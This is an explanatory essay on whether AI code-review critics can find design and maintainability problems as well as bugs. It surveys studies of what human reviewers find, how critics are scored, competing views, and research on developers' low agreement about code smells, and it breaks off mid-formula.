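# Whether AI critics can detect maintainability and design problems in code, not just local bugs

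## Bugs, design problems and what an AI critic does

In code review, developers other than the author read a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The practice goes back to the formal inspections of the 1970s, which used checklists and meetings. Today it mostly happens in writing, through a web tool, and often with a single reviewer. Many projects now also use an AI critic, which is a language model asked to find faults in code, either alone or as an agent with tools such as file search. Reviewers look for mistakes in what the program does and for weaknesses in how its parts fit together that will make it harder to change later. The question is whether AI critics find these weaknesses as well as they find mistakes.

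### From pull request to merge

An author submits work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a title and a description. If the reviewers approve it, someone merges it into the code base, the shared body of code from which the team builds the program. Reviewers mostly read the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them for context. They can easily open the rest of the code base, which may run to a million lines, but they don't have to.

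*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits code review into four steps. Someone decides which changes to review first. Reviewers then gather background, such as which files are affected and why the change was made. Next, they judge the code and write comments. Finally, the author revises the code, and the cycle may start again. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) defines a review round as one submission together with its review, and notes that a change can need one round or, if the reviewers are never satisfied, any number.

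Machines already do part of this work. *An Exploratory Study of Design Discussions that Occur During Peer Code Review* (El Zanaty, 2019) describes code review at OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud-computing projects. Bots scan each change for style errors and common mistakes and run the automated tests. Two core reviewers must also approve the change before it is merged. In principle, the bots leave people free to think about design.

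### Two kinds of fault

The standard division of review findings comes from *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009). A functional defect, or bug, may make the system fail when the code runs. A maintainability defect, which Mäntylä and Lassenius call an "evolvability defect", doesn't change the program's behaviour but makes the code harder to understand, modify or extend. Testing cannot find maintainability defects because a test compares the program's result with the expected one, and these defects don't change the result.

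Maintainability defects range from trivial to serious. Mäntylä and Lassenius sort them into documentation (mainly names and comments), visual representation (indentation, blank lines) and structure. Design problems belong under structure because they are faults in how code is divided, connected or abstracted. A reviewer can fix some of them by moving existing code, such as a function in the wrong module. Others need a different solution, as when an author has written something the project already provides. A reviewer can often spot misplaced code from the lines under review, but has to know the project to notice that new code duplicates existing code. This difference matters a good deal for AI critics, because a model has no information about a project beyond what it has read.

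Programmers describe design problems using terms such as duplication, coupling and cohesion. Duplication means that code for the same job appears in two places. If a shop's sign-up form and checkout page each have their own copy of the code that validates a postcode, fixing one copy leaves the other wrong. Coupling is the degree to which parts of a program depend on each other. It is too tight if, for example, the module that prints reports reads the billing module's database tables directly, because renaming a column in billing then breaks printing. Cohesion is how well the contents of one part belong together. A class that formats dates, sends e-mail and computes tax has very little cohesion.

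A code smell is a named pattern that programmers treat as a hint, but not proof, of a design problem. In Feature Envy, for example, a method works mainly with another class's data. If a method in the Invoice class reads five of Customer's fields and none of Invoice's, it probably belongs in Customer. Technical debt is future work that a shortcut creates. If a team types the tax rate into twelve files to meet a deadline, the next rate change takes an afternoon instead of a minute.

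### A discount on an invoice

Suppose an online shop stores its prices in whole cents, and a pull request adds discounts to its invoices. The diff contains this function:

```
+ def apply_discount(total_cents, percent):
+     hundredths = total_cents * (100 - percent)
+     return (hundredths + 50) // 100
```

The second line takes off the discount and leaves the amount in hundredths of a cent. The third rounds it to the nearest cent. The author has written three tests, all of which pass: 10 percent off 50.00 gives 45.00, 25 percent off 19.99 gives 14.99, and a discount of zero changes nothing.

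The function nevertheless has two faults. The first is a bug. The function never checks that the percentage lies between 0 and 100, so if a clerk types 120 instead of 12, an invoice for 50.00 comes to minus 10.00 and the shop owes its customer money. The second is a design problem, duplication. The shop's money module already has a routine, `round_to_cent`, that rounds in exactly the same way and that every other invoice calculation uses, but the author did not know about it and wrote the arithmetic again. The results agree for every possible input, so no invoice is wrong today.

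A fourth test requiring the function to reject a discount of 120 percent would expose the missing check. An attentive reviewer could also spot it in the diff, since all the evidence is in those three lines. Otherwise, it will show up the first time somebody mistypes a discount, possibly the same week.

No test of invoice totals can expose the duplicated rounding, because the totals are right. A reviewer who remembers `round_to_cent` would recognise it, and one who searches the code base for rounding before approving might too. A tool that compares text could easily miss it if the older routine does the same calculation with different statements. Mäntylä and Lassenius call this semantic duplication (their example is a program with both quicksort and heapsort, two methods of sorting a list) and expect that tools to detect it will be hard to build. If nobody notices the duplicate, perhaps two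 years later the rule for half cents changes, a developer edits `round_to_cent`, and the new rule applies to every invoice except the discounted ones. The design problem has then become a bug, and whoever investigates must first discover that the shop has two rounding routines. If the rule never changes, the duplicate may do almost no harm.

Few developers would defend this duplicate. But calling `round_to_cent` makes the discount code depend on the money module, and in other cases people would rather repeat three lines than add a dependency. A choice like this, between working solutions with different long-term merits, is a design trade-off.

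### What an AI critic reads and returns

Whoever sets up the critic must first decide how much code it sees. The narrowest input is the diff alone, or a single hunk of it (one run of neighbouring changed lines). A wider input adds the full text of the changed files. The widest gives an agent the whole repository (all of the project's code), with the ability to open and search files. Any of these is enough to catch the missing check on the discount. The old rounding routine is in a file that the pull request does not touch, so a critic with only the diff can at best guess that such a routine exists.

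Researchers have moved towards giving models more context. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, list several older test sets in which the model saw only one method or one hunk. Such tests can't show whether a model would notice duplication across files. Their own test set, MCR-Bench, supplies the title and description of the pull request, any linked issue reports, the full diff for the current round and the discussion so far. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three commercial and open-source agents (Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code) the entire repository before and after each change. The changes were to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, but the same set-up would work equally well for code. They also switched off web access and trimmed the project history so that the agents could not look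 up what human reviewers later wrote.

What a critic reports also depends on its instructions. A prompt may ask for bugs only, for anything worth a comment, or for particular faults from a checklist, and a critic told to look for crashes may not mention duplicated code. Some systems add evidence from other programs. Zheng and colleagues tested one, Hybrid-Review, that first runs static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, and then passes the warnings to the model as leads.

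The critic returns a list of findings. A typical finding gives a file and line, a description of the fault, and perhaps a severity and a proposed fix. Many products then filter the list before people see it, by merging repeats, dropping findings that look doubtful or trivial, or capping the number of comments. So a design problem can be missing from the final list because the model wasn't given the relevant file, because it was given the file but didn't detect the problem, or because the filter removed the finding.

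### How researchers score a critic

To score a critic, researchers compare its findings with a ground truth, a set of labels that they treat as correct. Often these labels come from what human reviewers wrote about the same change. Say the ground truth for some pull requests lists ten faults, and the critic reports eight findings, four of which match. Its precision, the share of its findings that match, is 4/8 or 0.5. Its recall, the share of the listed faults that it found, is 4/10 or 0.4. The usual single figure is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

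F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

An overall score can hide the difference between how well a critic finds bugs and how well it finds design problems. If six of the ten faults were bugs and four were design problems, and all four matches were bugs, then the critic's recall was 0.67 on bugs and zero on design problems.

The scores also depend on the labels. If the human reviewers of the discount had missed the duplicated rounding, a critic that correctly reported it would lose precision. The scores depend too on what counts as a match, since two reviewers rarely describe a fault in the same words. Yang and colleagues had two people judge each AI review, and counted a human concern as found only if the judge could quote a passage that raised it in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues used a language model as the judge, after checking several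 automatic methods against four senior developers. Methods that count shared words agreed poorly with the developers (0.21 and 0.27 on a weighted form of kappa), while the best model judge reached 0.73.

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two developers examine the same 100 classes, and each says that 20 have a design problem. If they agree on 12 of those and on 72 sound classes, they agree 84 percent of the time. Two people who each said "problem" at random 20 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of classes (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so the developers' kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

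### What human reviewers find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to catch defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected. In an earlier study, Mäntylä and Lassenius sat in on nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering design software, and collected the defect logs of 23 student groups who reviewed Java classes. About 75 percent of the 388 findings at the company and the 371 among the students concerned maintainability. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77 percent at the company and 85 percent among the students.

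Beller and colleagues got much the same result when they classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code during review. They studied changes because reviewers' comments may not lead to any. The changes came from ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Of the more than 30 open-source projects they looked at that claimed to review everything, they found only these two did. Maintainability accounted for 81 percent of the changes in a random sample of ConQAT's tasks, about 75 percent in its most recent tasks, and 69 percent in GROMACS.

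Three very different settings produced similar results, which is good evidence for the 75 percent figure as a description of what reviewers discuss and fix. However, the developers whom Mäntylä and Lassenius observed had tested their code before the review, so some of the bugs were already gone. More importantly, neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed, so the figure doesn't measure human recall on design problems, which could be quite low.

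Only part of the maintainability share concerns design. Structural problems made up 55 percent of the maintainability defects at the company and 44 percent among the students, or roughly 42 and 37 percent of all genuine defects. Even these figures overstate design problems, because "structure" includes unused code, overlong routines and clumsy individual statements. Duplication (textual or semantic), functionality in the wrong place and missing classes or functions accounted for only 42 of the 359 genuine defects the company's reviewers raised, or about 12 percent. The students raised fewer of these larger problems and more about single statements, perhaps because their programs were small and the course staff had supplied the design. In the two open-source projects, changes to comments made up about 20 percent of all changes and renamed identifiers another 10 percent, so these two surface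 matters account for about two-fifths of the maintainability share.

More recent data look similar. The defects in MCR-Bench come from reviews of merged pull requests in active GitHub projects, and each pull request went through at least two rounds of review. Zheng and colleagues class about 21 percent of the defects as structural, 35 percent as documentation or layout, 35 percent as functional, and 9 percent as requests for tests.

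El Zanaty studied design directly and found the lowest figures. El Zanaty and a collaborator read 2,817 comments from 220 reviews in two OpenStack projects, Nova and Neutron, and set aside anything about readability or documentation. Only 9 percent of the comments in Nova and 14 percent in Neutron concerned design, although about a third of the reviews contained at least one such comment. Part of the gap from the other studies arises because this total includes replies from the code's authors as well as comments pointing out faults. On the other hand, roughly one in seven of the design comments dealt with performance or side effects, which are arguably closer to bugs.

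All of these counts depend on people sorting findings into categories, which they do fairly consistently. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.79 for a sample of maintainability defects in Mäntylä and Lassenius, 0.72 in a pilot by El Zanaty, and 0.5 to 0.6 for the detailed categories in Beller and colleagues. But these raters were labelling findings that someone had already made, so kappa here doesn't measure whether two developers given the same code would raise the same design problem, which is a harder question.

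The OpenStack comments suggest that a critic would need to know the rest of the code base. About a quarter of the design comments pointed out redundant code. In about two-thirds of all the design comments, El Zanaty traced the problem to an author who did not know enough about the rest of the code, like the one who had never come across `round_to_cent`.

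## Four answers to the question

Engineers and researchers give four answers to the question of whether AI critics can find design problems. Some say that critics can, given a capable model and enough to read. Others say that critics can't yet do so in the cases that matter, because sound judgement depends on things the code doesn't state. Some doubt that there is much to find, since experienced reviewers disagree with each other about design. Others would divide the work among measuring tools, critics and people. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some support more than one.

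### Critics can find design problems

Optimists argue that design problems recur, and that programmers have spent decades naming and describing them in books and articles that language models learn from. A model should therefore be able to recognise Feature Envy in a program it has never seen, much as an experienced reviewer would. On this view, critics that still miss problems need either more skill, which better models will have, or more information, which they will get from wider access to the project.

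Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) give a cautious version of this answer in *Beyond Strict Rules*. Older smell detectors apply fixed rules, such as a limit on class length, whereas a model may be able to adapt its approach to the smell and the surrounding code. They tested this idea and got mixed results for the smells that depend most on context.

Vlad Khononov is more confident. Khononov's *Modularity Skills* is a plug-in for the coding agent Claude Code that reviews a whole code base for coupling problems. Plenty of AI tools already comment on edge cases and best practices, Khononov writes in its description, but the costly mistakes are elsewhere, in badly drawn boundaries between components. The plug-in rates each connection between two components on three scales. Strength is how much knowledge the components share. Distance is the cost of changing them together, which rises if they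 sit in different modules or belong to different teams. Volatility is the probability that they will need to change. With each scale reduced to high or low, the rule is:

balanced = (strength XOR distance) OR NOT volatility

XOR means that exactly one of the two is high. Components that share a lot of knowledge should be close together, and components that are far apart should share little. The arrangement doesn't matter if they hardly ever change. In the online shop, the discount function repeats the rounding arithmetic of `round_to_cent`. The two copies are in different modules but share a lot of knowledge, because each must round exactly as the other does. They are out of balance if the rounding rule is likely to change, and harmless otherwise.

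Khononov has an interest in the plug-in's success, because the coupling model is Khononov's own and businesses have to ask for a licence to use the plug-in. But Birgitta Böckeler, who leads work on AI-assisted software delivery at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports a favourable trial in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). Böckeler ran the plug-in with Claude Opus 4.7 on a web application that AI had written with hardly any guidance on design. The critic pointed out nearly identical code in three files, a page that had its own version of a procedure other pages shared, and authentication code inside a component that was only supposed to connect modules. Böckeler thought the findings valid and some of them quite concerning. A second run found a problem that the first had missed, and nobody knows how many problems both runs missed.

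The trial also casts doubt on how much it helps a model to have read the literature. Böckeler had earlier told the same model to work from a looser prompt and a table of coupling measurements. It objected to a component that Böckeler had introduced on purpose, and to a data definition that the two halves of the application shared for good reason. What the model had learned about coupling in training was the same both times. The plug-in supplied an explicit theory and let the model read the code, and Böckeler couldn't tell which of these made the difference.

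A more serious difficulty is the assumption that a critic can be given whatever information it lacks. Atlassian, which sells an AI code reviewer, argues for this in *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history*. It says an experienced reviewer's knowledge comes from earlier reviews, not from a style guide, so it gave its critic past pull requests. That should help when somebody has written the relevant knowledge down. Khononov's plug-in, however, also prompts the user for information about the business, the teams and the known problem areas, so some of the context comes from what the user knows. Volatility also has to be forecast, and the shop's code and old pull requests may contain no hint that the tax authority is about to change the rule for half cents.

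### The code leaves out what a reviewer needs

People who think AI critics fall short on design can accept that models know design patterns. They argue that a programming problem usually has several working solutions, and that the best one depends on the project's constraints, past decisions and future requirements. The diff contains little of this information, and the rest of the code base may not contain much more. A critic that reads only code can therefore be good at finding bugs, since the evidence for them is often in the code, but poor at judging design.

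*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A huge page is a block of memory much larger than the usual unit, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) must erase its old contents before a program can use it. One patch did this with a function called `folio_zero_range`, and reviewers suggested `folio_zero_user` instead. Both functions erase the page, so a test that checked whether it was empty would pass with either. But with some settings, `folio_zero_range` can erase the page in one go, which is fast, while `folio_zero_user` works through it in pieces and lets other tasks run in between, which keeps the machine responsive. The better choice depends on the page size, the processor type and the settings that control when one task may interrupt another.

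Engineers at Uber reached a similar view of their own critic, an internal tool that the company doesn't sell. In *uReview*, Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025) write that it is much better at catching bugs than at assessing system design. They attribute this to the fact that, at the time, it had access to the code but not to past pull requests, database schemas or technical documentation. They expected this to change as it gained access to these, so they agree with the optimists about the remedy.

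Böckeler (2026) writes in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that developers know which technical debt their team tolerates for business reasons, and which conventions are essential and which are only habit. A coding agent starts without this knowledge, and documents may not supply it. Böckeler was writing about agents that produce code, but a critic built on the same models also starts without it.

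Not every complaint about critics supports this argument. In *AI Code Review Is Great at Nitpicks, Terrible at Systems*, a pseudonymous C# developer, incompletedeveloper (2026), asked OpenAI's Codex to review an old business application, first with a one-line prompt and then with a coding standard and a scorecard. Codex gave the architecture a passable mark, but the developer thought it deserved a terrible one because the business logic depended directly on the library that handles the database. That dependency is visible in the code, and the developer had told Codex what good architecture looked like. If the developer is right, Codex missed the problem or gave it too little weight, and more project history would not obviously have helped. This was one person's trial on one application.

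The weakest step in the argument is from "the code doesn't state it" to "the critic can't know it". Linux developers discuss patches on public mailing lists, and in April 2025 they had already debated the conflict between fast erasing and responsiveness over a different patch. Zhou and colleagues built a system, DesignLore, that collects such precedents and gives them to a critic. This improved the critic's scores, though they stayed low. Because an old decision may no longer apply, Zhou and colleagues have the critic check each precedent against the current code before relying on it.

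A critic could see the repeated files and misplaced authentication code in Böckeler's application by reading the application, without knowing its history. Most of the redundant code that El Zanaty's OpenStack reviewers complained about would also be visible in the repository. Missing context therefore seems a better explanation for failures on trade-offs like the huge page than for failures on plain duplication by a critic that can search every file. Anyone who says that critics fail "where it matters" also needs to show that trade-offs matter more than faults visible in the code.

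### There may be no fact to detect

A more radical view is that many design questions have no right answer for a critic to find. A test or specification can usually settle whether code has a bug, but the ground truth for design is often whatever a change's reviewers happened to write, and other reviewers might have written something else. A critic's low score against their comments may just reflect a difference in taste. On this view, its makers would do better to concentrate on bugs.

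Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWR-Bench*, come closest to this view. They found that a review tool did better on functional defects than on maintainability defects in Python projects. They suggested that many maintainability defects are optional improvements, where one reviewer asks for a different approach and another would have accepted the existing one. They recommend that toolmakers prioritize functional defects and present everything else as optional.

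They offer this explanation only as an untested hypothesis, though, and their own data suggest another. They found that the tool raised false alarms about bugs most often because it ignored the surrounding code. A critic that misjudges bugs because it lacks context will probably misjudge design for the same reason, regardless of anyone's tastes.

Uber's experience offers some support for concentrating on bugs. Its developers gave poor ratings to comments about readability, style and minor logging changes, and uReview now suppresses the kinds of comment they found least useful. But these are mostly superficial matters, and Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that the same developers welcomed comments about breaches of coding best practice. Their dislike of small stylistic points therefore isn't good evidence that they would dislike a warning about a badly placed module.

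Experts disagree about design. John Ousterhout and Robert Martin, who have each written a well-known book on the subject, discussed their differences for several months, ending in February 2025. One difference was over a class from Martin's book that generates prime numbers using eight very short methods. Martin split it up so that each method would have a descriptive name and do one thing. Ousterhout found the result hard to read, because understanding one method meant reading several others. They also disagreed about whether two lines that set totals to zero should be a separate method. Ousterhout (2025) invited comments in *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, and the developer Artem Zakirullin predicted that five developers applying Martin's "one thing" rule would split the same code in different ways.

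Yet Ousterhout and Martin both judged code by how easily another programmer could understand it. Ousterhout pointed out that one method triggered a change to stored data, though its name suggested that it only answered a yes-or-no question. He added that the program would work only if it checked numbers in ascending order. Martin replied that a reader would already have seen the order, but conceded that he didn't much like the hidden change now that he knew of it. So the two could recognise the same problem while disagreeing about how long a method should be. A critic that reported the hidden change would have been useful to both of them.

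It is therefore doubtful that disagreement between reviewers shows there is no fact about whether a design is bad. In a Thoughtworks podcast, Martin Fowler, the company's chief scientist, defines a healthy code base as one that people can easily change. By that standard, calling a design bad is partly a prediction that the code will be hard to change, and researchers can check it by watching what happens to the code. Two reviewers may disagree because one of them predicts badly.

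Reviewers who disagree may also be picturing different circumstances. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the amount of review a change needs depends on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will live and how many people must understand it. Much the same facts determine whether a duplicate matters. A reviewer can reasonably ignore the second rounding routine in the shop's discount code if they think the code is a prototype, or object to it if they expect to maintain the code for ten years. Once the reviewers know which it is, some of their disagreement should disappear. The case for "no fact" depends on the disagreement that remains, and it is hard to say in advance how much that would be.

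### Divide the work

Experienced engineers often ask which tool suits which fault instead of answering the general question. On this view, conventional software should measure whatever it can, because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. AI critics should handle faults that have a name or a written rule but require some understanding of the code to recognize, and people should decide the trade-offs.

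According to Böckeler's article on harness engineering, tools that follow fixed rules reliably catch copied code, functions with too many paths through them, and breaches of the intended structure. Language models can partly handle needlessly elaborate solutions and code that does the same job in different words, but they are expensive and their answers vary. Neither reliably catches unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions. Böckeler lists over-engineering among both the problems that models partly handle and those that nothing reliably catches, so the boundary isn't sharp. Fowler (2026) takes much the same view in *Fragments*, assigning exploratory work and fuzzy rules to models, and objective rules to conventional checks.

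Uber already works in a similar way. It checks simple patterns with linters, which test code against fixed rules, and gives its critic the rules that linters can't easily check. One Uber rule requires programmers to use the standard time library for anything to do with time. To enforce it, a tool has to recognise when a whole number in the code stands for a duration, and Roy Choudhary and colleagues found models far better at this. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Uber's speakers have since proposed that, as automation grows, people should stay involved through their judgement of architecture, the business domain and the product.

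In the shop example, a critic would find the duplicated rounding, and a person would then decide whether the discount code should depend on the money module.

The proposal relies a good deal on measurement, and some of the objections to this come from its own supporters. On the Thoughtworks podcast, Adam Tornhill says that no single number captures code quality. He founded CodeScene, which sells code analysis that combines 25 measurements. Rebecca Parsons, formerly Thoughtworks' chief technology officer, describes a different difficulty. Thoughtworks had measured the complexity of many people's solutions to a few set problems, and for each problem, every program below a certain level of complexity was wrong. A single limit on complexity could therefore be generous for one problem and too strict for every correct solution to another.

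Böckeler ran into both difficulties in practice. The coupling measurements were of little use until a model interpreted them, and the right amount of coupling depended heavily on context. When Böckeler limited the length of files and functions, the coding agent complied by splitting parts of the user interface into smaller and smaller pieces. This made the connections between the pieces worse, because they had to pass long lists of values to one another. Böckeler concluded that measuring tools alone can't help much with modularity, and that AI is needed to interpret the code and consider trade-offs. Critics would then do part of the work that a strict division would reserve for people.

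It is also uncertain whether people will do their share. Not every project can spare two core reviewers for each change, as OpenStack does. Osmani argues that agents now produce code faster than anyone can read it, and cites figures from Faros AI, which sells to software teams, showing a rise in pull requests merged without review. If a critic leaves the trade-offs to a human reviewer and nobody reviews the change, the critic has in effect approved them.

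### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can help to settle:

1. How far do people agree on what counts as a design problem? If experienced developers who read the same code rarely object to the same things, a critic's low score tells us little about its ability.
2. Do the design problems that people and tools flag cost anything later? If they do, the later cost gives researchers a standard that doesn't depend on taste. If they don't, a critic that ignores them loses little.
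3. Can models recognise code smells when someone asks about them directly? The optimists need this to be true, and so do those who would give critics the named patterns.
4. Do critics find fewer design problems than bugs when they review real changes? A model might recognise a smell in a single class and still overlook it in a pull request, where nobody has told it what to look for.
5. Does project knowledge close the gap? If past discussions, documents and the full repository help a lot, then critics mainly lack information. If they help only a little, the trouble may lie in the models' judgement or in the labels.
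6. Do the people who approve changes, and the raters whose judgements help to train models, notice design problems at all? If they mostly don't, people are a weak safeguard for trade-offs, and training may not make new models better at design even as it makes them better at finding bugs.

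## How far people agree on what counts as a design problem

When developers judge the design of the same code separately, their agreement is generally low but usually above chance. If many design questions have no right answer, they should agree hardly more often than chance. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly with Java code and mostly with code smells, since raters can accept or reject a named smell. Agreement varies a good deal with the smell and with how the raters decide.

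### Named smells

Hozano, Garcia and colleagues (2018) ran the broadest test in *Are you smelling it?*, with 75 developers from universities and industry and 15 code smells. For each smell, 12 developers looked at the same 15 pieces of code from open-source projects and said whether each one had the smell. They had a short definition from Martin Fowler's catalogue but no examples, and could read the whole file and browse the rest of the project.

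Agreement was low for all 15 smells. Kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 for Data Class (a class that holds data and does little else), Long Method, God Class (a class that does far too much, which other studies call Blob or Large Class) and Feature Envy. For the other eleven, including Duplicated Code, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. If developers each see a smell in half of the code, a kappa of 0.3 means that two of them agree 65 percent of the time. If one developer were scored as a critic against the other's answers, precision and recall would both be 0.65, or 0.55 at a kappa of 0.1.

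The raters disagreed even about Long Method, which sounds like a matter of counting lines. All 12 agreed on only two of the 15 methods, and at least two people dissented on ten of them. When Hozano and colleagues asked the developers how they decided, six said they went by the number of lines, three also considered loops and branches, and three asked themselves whether they could split the method up. Among the six who counted lines, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.45, but they had no common limit. One called every method of more than 56 lines too long, and another only those of more than 92. These two used the same measure but disagreed about the limit, which is a milder disagreement than the sceptics have in mind.

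A second study gives the sceptics more support. In *Analysing Agreement among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*, Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues ran an online survey that showed people five classes from Apache Lucene, a search library, along with definitions of the two smells. Among the 92 people who gave valid answers, kappa was −0.005 on God Class and 0.013 on Feature Envy, and neither differs reliably from zero. Leaving out the 19 people with no experience of design smells raised the God Class figure only to 0.019. European respondents agreed somewhat more on God Class, at 0.18. But with only five classes, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Hozano and colleagues used 15 pieces of code per smell, so their figures deserve more weight.

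Automated detectors disagree too. Alkharabsheh and colleagues also ran five smell detectors on 12,587 classes. Each flagged between 159 and 1,235 of them as God Classes, but all five agreed on only 24. The people who built these tools evidently chose different rules and limits.

For *MLCQ*, Madeyski and Lewowski had 26 developers make 14,739 judgements of 4,770 classes and methods, rating the code smells Blob, Data Class, Long Method and Feature Envy as absent, minor, major or critical. They gave the developers no definitions because they wanted to learn what working developers understand by these names. They report less agreement on classes than on methods, and say this is why classes needed more repeat reviews. But some of the extra reviews may have happened because reviewers flagged classes more often than methods, and only code that a first reviewer had flagged got a second review.

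Madeyski and Lewowski (2023), in *Detecting code smells using industry-relevant data*, later trained conventional machine-learning models on these labels and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best algorithm reached 0.81 for Long Method, 0.57 for Data Class, 0.51 for Blob and 0.31 for Feature Envy. A model can learn labels only if they follow some pattern, so the reviewers must have been fairly consistent about long methods. However, eight developers from one company supplied about 55 percent of the reviews, so some of the pattern may reflect that company's conventions. The low score for Feature Envy is weaker evidence that reviewers disagreed, because the models worked from at most 14 measurements per method, which may not have captured which class's data the method was using.

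*Developers' perception matters*, a separate experiment with 63 developers and ten smells, found that the accuracy of all seven machine-learning techniques depended on how far the developers agreed. That makes the high scores in some of the literature look suspicious. In *How far are we from reproducible research on code smell detection?*, Lewowski and Madeyski (2022) call it counterintuitive that detectors do so well when developers agree so little. One likely explanation is that many older datasets contain the judgements of a single researcher, a few students or another tool. A detector can score well on such a dataset by imitating one person, so a high score is weak evidence that someone else would accept its findings.

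In a check by Li and colleagues, two people reviewed a sample of warnings that static-analysis tools gave about AI-written code. They agreed on 91 percent of the sample, with a kappa of 0.82, which is high by the usual standards. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) nevertheless cites this check as confirming that people agree little on smells. The check excluded structural smells and naming conventions, so it is decent evidence that people agree about specific, local warnings but has almost no bearing on whether they agree about design.

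Whether a smell is present and whether it is a problem are also separate questions. *Less is More* (2016) reports that two surveys of developers had only three high-priority smells in common: duplicated code, large classes and long methods. Yet Hozano's raters could barely agree on which code was an example of duplication. People can also recognize a smell but disagree on whether it is a problem. *Smells Depend on the Context* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners about 31 bad habits in the use of issue trackers, the systems in which teams record bugs and tasks. Every habit was familiar to at least some of them, but in 98 of 290 comments on whether a habit was a problem, the answer was "no" or "it depends". Issue trackers aren't code, but a developer could easily give the same answers about a repeated function.

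### Maintainability as a whole

Raters might do better if they didn't have to fit their objections to a catalogue. *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) asked 70 professionals how far they agreed with five statements about a Java class, on a four-point scale with no neutral option: it was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it should be split up, and it was maintainable overall. The professionals made 1,976 ratings, and the final dataset covers 519 classes from nine projects, with at least three valid ratings per class.

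When two people rated the same class, they differed on at least one of the five statements 73 percent of the time, though this counts even a single step from "strongly agree" to "weakly agree". In 17 percent of pairs, the answers were more than five points apart in total, or more than one point per statement on average, and in about 1 percent they were more than ten points apart. One class in this last group contained both simple and complex methods, and had good comments but variable names that explained little. One expert rated it thoroughly maintainable and another thoroughly unmaintainable, and Schnappinger and colleagues thought both ratings could be justified.

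These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they can't be compared with the kappas for smells. About 78 percent of the classes were rated on the maintainable side of the scale, and experts easily agree about sound classes. Still, the experts' ratings share a pattern. In *Human level ordinal maintainability prediction*, models that used a few simple measurements matched the experts' consensus about as well as an average individual expert did. The most useful measurements were structural, such as the size of the class and its methods. Given one class that was easy to maintain and one that was hard, such a model would rank them correctly about 82 percent of the time.

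So AI critics have something to detect, though part of it may be little more than code size, which can be measured without them. The raters also saw only one class at a time. Schnappinger and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out copied code and coupling between classes, which they regard as major aspects of quality. Their evidence that people share a standard is therefore weakest for the faults that matter most when judging design.

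### Whether definitions and discussion help

A definition alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people agree, since Hozano and Alkharabsheh both supplied one and participants still disagreed. Experience doesn't seem to be enough either. Hozano and colleagues compared developers by their experience with programming, Java and code smells, and none of these consistently raised agreement.

Using the same method to identify a smell helped more. For all 12 smells where Hozano and colleagues could reliably calculate agreement, developers who had described the most popular method agreed more with each other than the full group did. Kappa rose above 0.6 for Data Class and for Primitive Obsession (using plain numbers and text where the program needs its own type), but only from 0.24 to 0.25 for Feature Envy. These subgroups were small, and the researchers formed them afterwards from the methods developers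 described, so teaching everyone the same method might not have the same effect.

*A solution for manual code smell annotation based on prescriptive annotation paradigm* (Prokić, 2025) uses prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a given standard and set their own opinions aside. This should make labels more consistent, but agreement then shows that people can follow the standard and leaves open whether the standard identifies bad design. For example, if a team decides that 60 lines is too long for a method, raters can agree on which methods are too long even if nobody considers some of them a problem.

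Working together may increase agreement, as a written standard does. In Schnappinger's study, pairs of raters within one company differed by more than five points in 9.9 percent of cases, compared with 17.2 percent overall. The other groups showed no such improvement, and Schnappinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was shared taste or familiarity with the same kind of software. Either would help a critic that serves one team, because the critic could learn that team's standard.

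There is much less evidence on whether discussion brings people closer to agreement. Schnappinger's raters were not available to talk to each other, and Hozano's answered individually. For *Smells Depend on the Context*, researchers coded in two rounds, and their agreement rose from 74 percent to 100 percent after a session to align their views. However, they were classifying interview answers and needed a single label for each. Ousterhout and Martin's long exchange brought them closer on the hidden side effect but not on method length. It seems plausible that discussion helps most when one person has noticed something the other missed, and least when they weigh the same facts differently.

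### What each kind of ground truth leaves out

To score a critic, researchers have to turn these judgements into labels. They can pool several people's ratings, collect reviewers' comments, or look at what authors then changed.

Pooling works better than the low kappas might suggest. If each rater's errors are independent, they tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates how well the average of *n* raters would correlate with the average of *n* others:

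reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

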